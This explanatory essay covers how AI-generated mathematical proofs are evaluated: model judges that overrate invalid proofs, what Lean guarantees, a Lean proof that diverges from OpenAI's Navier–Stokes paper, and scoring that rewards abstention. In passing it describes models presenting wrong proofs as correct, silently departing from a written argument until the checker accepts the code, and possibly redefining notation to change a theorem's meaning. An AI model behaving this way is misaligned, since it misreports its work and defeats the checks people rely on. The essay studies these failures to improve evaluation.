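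QEDBench comes closer to such a test. Its 272 problems come from graduate textbooks and qualifying exams in ten subjects, and the researchers reworded them all to make recall harder. Experts graded the proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or more as a pass, and seven model judges graded them too. Gonzalez and colleagues single out four judges for overrating the proofs, by an average of up to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick.

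Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if it passed every proof that the experts passed, the remaining 22.5% of all proofs must have come from the 32.3% that the experts failed. It therefore passed at least about 70% of the bad proofs, and at most about 75% of the proofs it passed were good.

All seven judges in QEDBench are now old models, so the size of these errors doesn't apply to current ones. One of the judges, GPT-5.2 Pro, also drafted the marking schemes, which experts then revised, so it may have had an advantage in applying them.

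ProofGrader, a judge built to grade competition proofs using a reference solution and a marking scheme, still gives too much credit to some polished but invalid arguments. Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that specialised judges agree well with people on olympiad problems, where official marking schemes are detailed. They found larger gaps between judges and people at university level, where such schemes are less common.

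These errors matter most when a system uses the judge to choose among many attempts. Suppose 5% of a model's attempts at a hard problem are valid, and the judge accepts 95% of the valid attempts and 30% of the invalid ones. Then only about 14% of the accepted attempts are valid. Generating more attempts raises the chance that at least one is valid, but it also produces more invalid attempts that the judge accepts.

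Anyone who uses a model to grade proofs should have experts grade a sample of the same proofs, including plenty of invalid ones. They should report the share of invalid proofs that the model accepted. An overall agreement rate can hide these errors, because if 95% of the proofs in a sample are valid, a model that accepts every proof agrees with the experts 95% of the time.

### What a formal checker guarantees

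A formal checker isn't affected by writing style or fatigue. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms unless the checking program has a flaw, which is unlikely. But the formal statement may not mean what the reader thinks it means.

Standard definitions in Lean can differ from everyday usage. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers gives 0 when the result would otherwise be negative, so 3 − 5 is 0 and 3 − 5 + 5 is 5. The rule that a − b + b equals a is therefore false for natural numbers in Lean. Someone who translates a theorem into Lean without noticing this may write a false statement, or a true one that is much easier to prove than the original.

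A model can also change the meaning of a statement without changing how it looks. Lean lets users define their own notation, so a model could redefine a familiar symbol before the theorem. For ArXivLean, the benchmark of 41 recent research results, the MathArena team uses a tool called Comparator to check that the model has proved the original statement.

Comparator checks that the model has proved the Lean statement it was given, but it can't detect a mistake in that statement, so a human check is also necessary. In ArXivLean, a language model translates each result into Lean, and a human expert then checks the translation.

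Although the models could run Lean code, search Lean's libraries and store lemmas for later use, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 tied for the best score on ArXivLean with only 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 15%.

Formal proofs have become easier to produce, but they are still expensive for hard problems. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, writes that producing them was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. Models now do much of this work, but *Beyond Benchmarks* notes that systems designed for it can cost more than $50 per problem.

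Lean, like any proof checker, also can't resolve a dispute over whether a correct statement is the one people wanted to settle. Howlett describes such a dispute in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reporting that OpenAI's proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize only through "a controversial loophole".

### When the paper and the code contain different proofs

Developers often publish a paper together with a Lean proof, and readers may assume that Lean has checked the paper. A small example in Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, shows why this can be wrong. The task is to prove that

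x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1.

The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 while the original expression gives 1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative when x is below 1.

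The model returned a valid Lean proof. It had found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in which neither factor is negative when x ≥ −1. The written proof is still wrong, but a reader who saw only that the code ran without errors would have no reason to suspect this.

This happens because a model translating a written proof into Lean typically revises its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, but nothing checks whether the code follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

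Bastounis and colleagues found two such differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The first is in a lemma about the equation Nφ = F, where F is a known smooth function of two periodic variables, N is the derivative in a fixed direction, and φ is the unknown. The lemma limits the size of φ and its first m derivatives in terms of the derivatives of F. According to the paper, m + 4 derivatives of F are enough, but the closest result in the Lean code uses m + 5.

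The extra derivative comes from a different calculation. Both versions split F into waves with frequencies k:

1. Solving for φ means dividing the part of F at each frequency by a number that can be as small as about 1/(1 + |k|). This can multiply that part by up to about 1 + |k|.
2. Taking m derivatives of φ multiplies it by up to about |k|ᵐ more.
3. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its part at frequency k shrinks at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺⁴. This leaves terms of size 1/(1 + |k|)³, and their sum over all frequencies in two dimensions is finite.

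The Lean proof uses one more derivative of F and gets terms that shrink like the inverse fourth power. Their sum is also finite, but the lemma is weaker because it assumes more about F. The whole proof passes Lean's check, so the weaker lemma is evidently enough for it, but the proof does not establish the paper's stronger lemma.

The second difference is in a step toward proving that two solutions must be the same. The paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean version also uses how fast this difference changes from place to place. The paper relies on a theorem from the literature, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact that is easier to prove. The easier route makes it easier to produce a proof that Lean accepts. That may be why the model used it, but the difference alone doesn't show this.

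These findings don't show that the paper is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether its proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. OpenAI described the code only as a formalisation of the paper's results and did not promise that every step would match.

OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. The company said its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Anders Hansen, who led the study at the University of Cambridge, thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution. Kevin Buzzard criticized the AI companies for doing only one part of the job.

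If there are two proofs, Lean has checked one and experts still have to check the other. A mathematician who wants to use the theorem can rely on the Lean proof, but can't assume that Lean has checked a lemma in the form the paper gives. The stronger version of the lemma about Nφ = F may be correct, but confidence in its proof depends on the reliability of the people who have read it.

Comparing a paper with its code is slow. Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking. A model can help. When the researchers directed GPT-6 Astra to each of the two passages and asked for discrepancies, it described them in about three minutes. But they had told it where to look, so this result doesn't show that it could reliably find every difference in a 166-page paper.

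Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case. By their measure, resolving the ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop, which no program can solve in general. Their result concerns all possible texts, so people can still compare a particular paper with its code, as the researchers did.

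### A score that makes abstention worthwhile

Even perfect grading can encourage bad behaviour if a wrong proof and an admission of failure both earn zero. Kalai and colleagues, who trace the habit of guessing to this kind of scoring, suggest choosing a confidence threshold t and telling the model what it is. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer earns

−t / (1 − t).

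If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t).

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 90% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 75%, answering and abstaining both have an expected score of zero.

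The threshold should reflect how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct proof saves a mathematician two hours and a wrong one wastes six, a wrong proof does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, so t should be 0.75. Someone who can check every answer with a quick program might choose a threshold close to zero.

The choice can change which model comes out ahead. Suppose two models attempt 100 problems:

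| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Usual score | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 | −60 |
| Model B | 48 | 4 | 48 | 48 | 44 | 36 |

Model A wins under the usual scoring and loses under both of the others. If a report gives the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, readers can calculate the score for the threshold that suits them.

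A model scores well under this rule only if it can estimate its own chance of success. A model that estimates a 90% chance but is right only 60% of the time will keep answering and lose an average of 0.6 points per problem. The loss is fair because a user who relied on the model's estimates would also be harmed.

Proof problems need one more adjustment, because olympiad graders give partial credit. If a plausible but incomplete argument can earn two points out of seven, the scoring rewards a model for presenting that argument as a proof. A designer can remove this incentive by giving partial credit only when the missing step is clearly identified, for example with "I could not prove this lemma", and applying the penalty when the gap is hidden.

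### False claims and unreliable successes

The solve rate does not show how often a model presents a wrong proof as correct. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 problems. The first also claims to have solved the other 40, so 60% of its claims are true. The second makes only five false claims and abstains on the remaining 35 problems, so 92% of its claims are true. People could rely much more on the second model, even though both have the same solve rate.

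A report should therefore give the false-claim rate separately and state what it is a percentage of. The second model's five false claims are 5% of all its attempts, 8% of its claims and 12.5% of its failures. For false-statement items, the report should also give the share of true statements that the model rejects.

Averages over repeated attempts can also hide important differences between models. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, is useful to someone who can recognise a correct solution, but someone who can't needs to know how often all k attempts are correct. The table compares two invented models that both succeed in 80% of all attempts.

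| | One attempt | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Solves each problem in 80% of attempts | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |

The second model is better for a user who has a program to check the answers. The first is more predictable, so a user can learn which problems to give it.

To estimate the chance that k attempts all succeed, a researcher can run each problem n times, count the c successes and calculate

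C(c, k) / C(n, k).

To estimate the chance that a model solves a problem on all of k attempts, a researcher calculates the share of all possible groups of k recorded attempts that contain only successes, then averages this share over all the problems. With six successes in eight attempts and k = 4, 15 of the 70 possible groups contain only successes, so the estimate for that problem is 21%. Raising the success rate of 75% to the fourth power gives 32%, but that method gives estimates that are too high on average when the number of attempts is small.

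Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty, even when a model makes no mistakes. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of no failures in 30 independent trials is (1 − q)³⁰. This falls to 5% when q is about 9.5%, so a perfect score on 30 trials is compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in ten. A common way to approximate this limit is to divide three by the number of trials, which gives 10% here. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 trials without a failure.

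These trials must use different problems, because thirty correct answers to the same question show that the model is reliable on that question but give almost no evidence about how it will do on another.

Scores in the middle of the range are uncertain too. GPT-5.5 proved seven of the 41 theorems in ArXivLean, so the 95% interval for its success rate on similar theorems runs from about 9% to 31%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score corresponds to six theorems, and a difference of one is too small to show which model is better.

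An overall average may also combine very different kinds of problems. In QEDBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every problem on ordinary differential equations but only 27.3% of those in combinatorics. Gonzalez and colleagues point out that proofs about differential equations often follow a known recipe, while combinatorics more often requires constructing something new. This is roughly the difference between routine and insight problems, though each subject contains both. The percentages are rough because each subject has only about 27 problems on average, but the gap is too wide to dismiss as chance.

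### When a poor set-up hides ability

A low score can also come from the way researchers ran the model, a problem called under-elicitation. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed much less than its full ability until the MathArena team raised the model's limit on tool calls.

QEDBench limited the models to 16,384 tokens of output and gave some up to 2,000 seconds to respond. A model that returned no valid proof after three retries scored zero, because the researchers considered a model that returns nothing to be of no use to a user. This rule is reasonable for testing a finished product, but as a measure of mathematical ability, it scores a lost connection or reasoning cut off by the token limit like a bad proof. Reporting missing answers separately would let readers tell the difference.

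The MathArena team allows no tools on ArXivMath, to protect the benchmark from contamination. The scores may therefore underestimate what the models can do for a mathematician who lets them search and run code.

A generous set-up can make a model look more reliable than it is. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. A developer who publishes the best of the 64 has shown that the model can solve the problem, but a user who gets one attempt will usually see it fail.

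Cost also matters when comparing models. In MathArena's comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 had an expected cost about two and a half times that of GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 scored higher on every benchmark. Running every model on every test would be too expensive, so some of MathArena's overall averages include scores predicted from a model's results on other tests. This is a sensible way to save money, as long as readers can see which scores were measured.

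To make a result interpretable, a report should include:

- the exact version of the model, the prompt and the settings
- the number of attempts, and how the researchers chose the one they graded
- the tools the model could use, including any access to the web
- the limits on time and output, and the total cost
- who or what graded the solutions, and how often that grader accepts invalid proofs
- the number of wrong, missing and abstained answers, with intervals for the main rates

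Sometimes even the proof is unpublished. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI said that a model had solved part of another Millennium Prize problem by proving the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, other mathematicians can't check the argument, the statement it proves or how the model found it.
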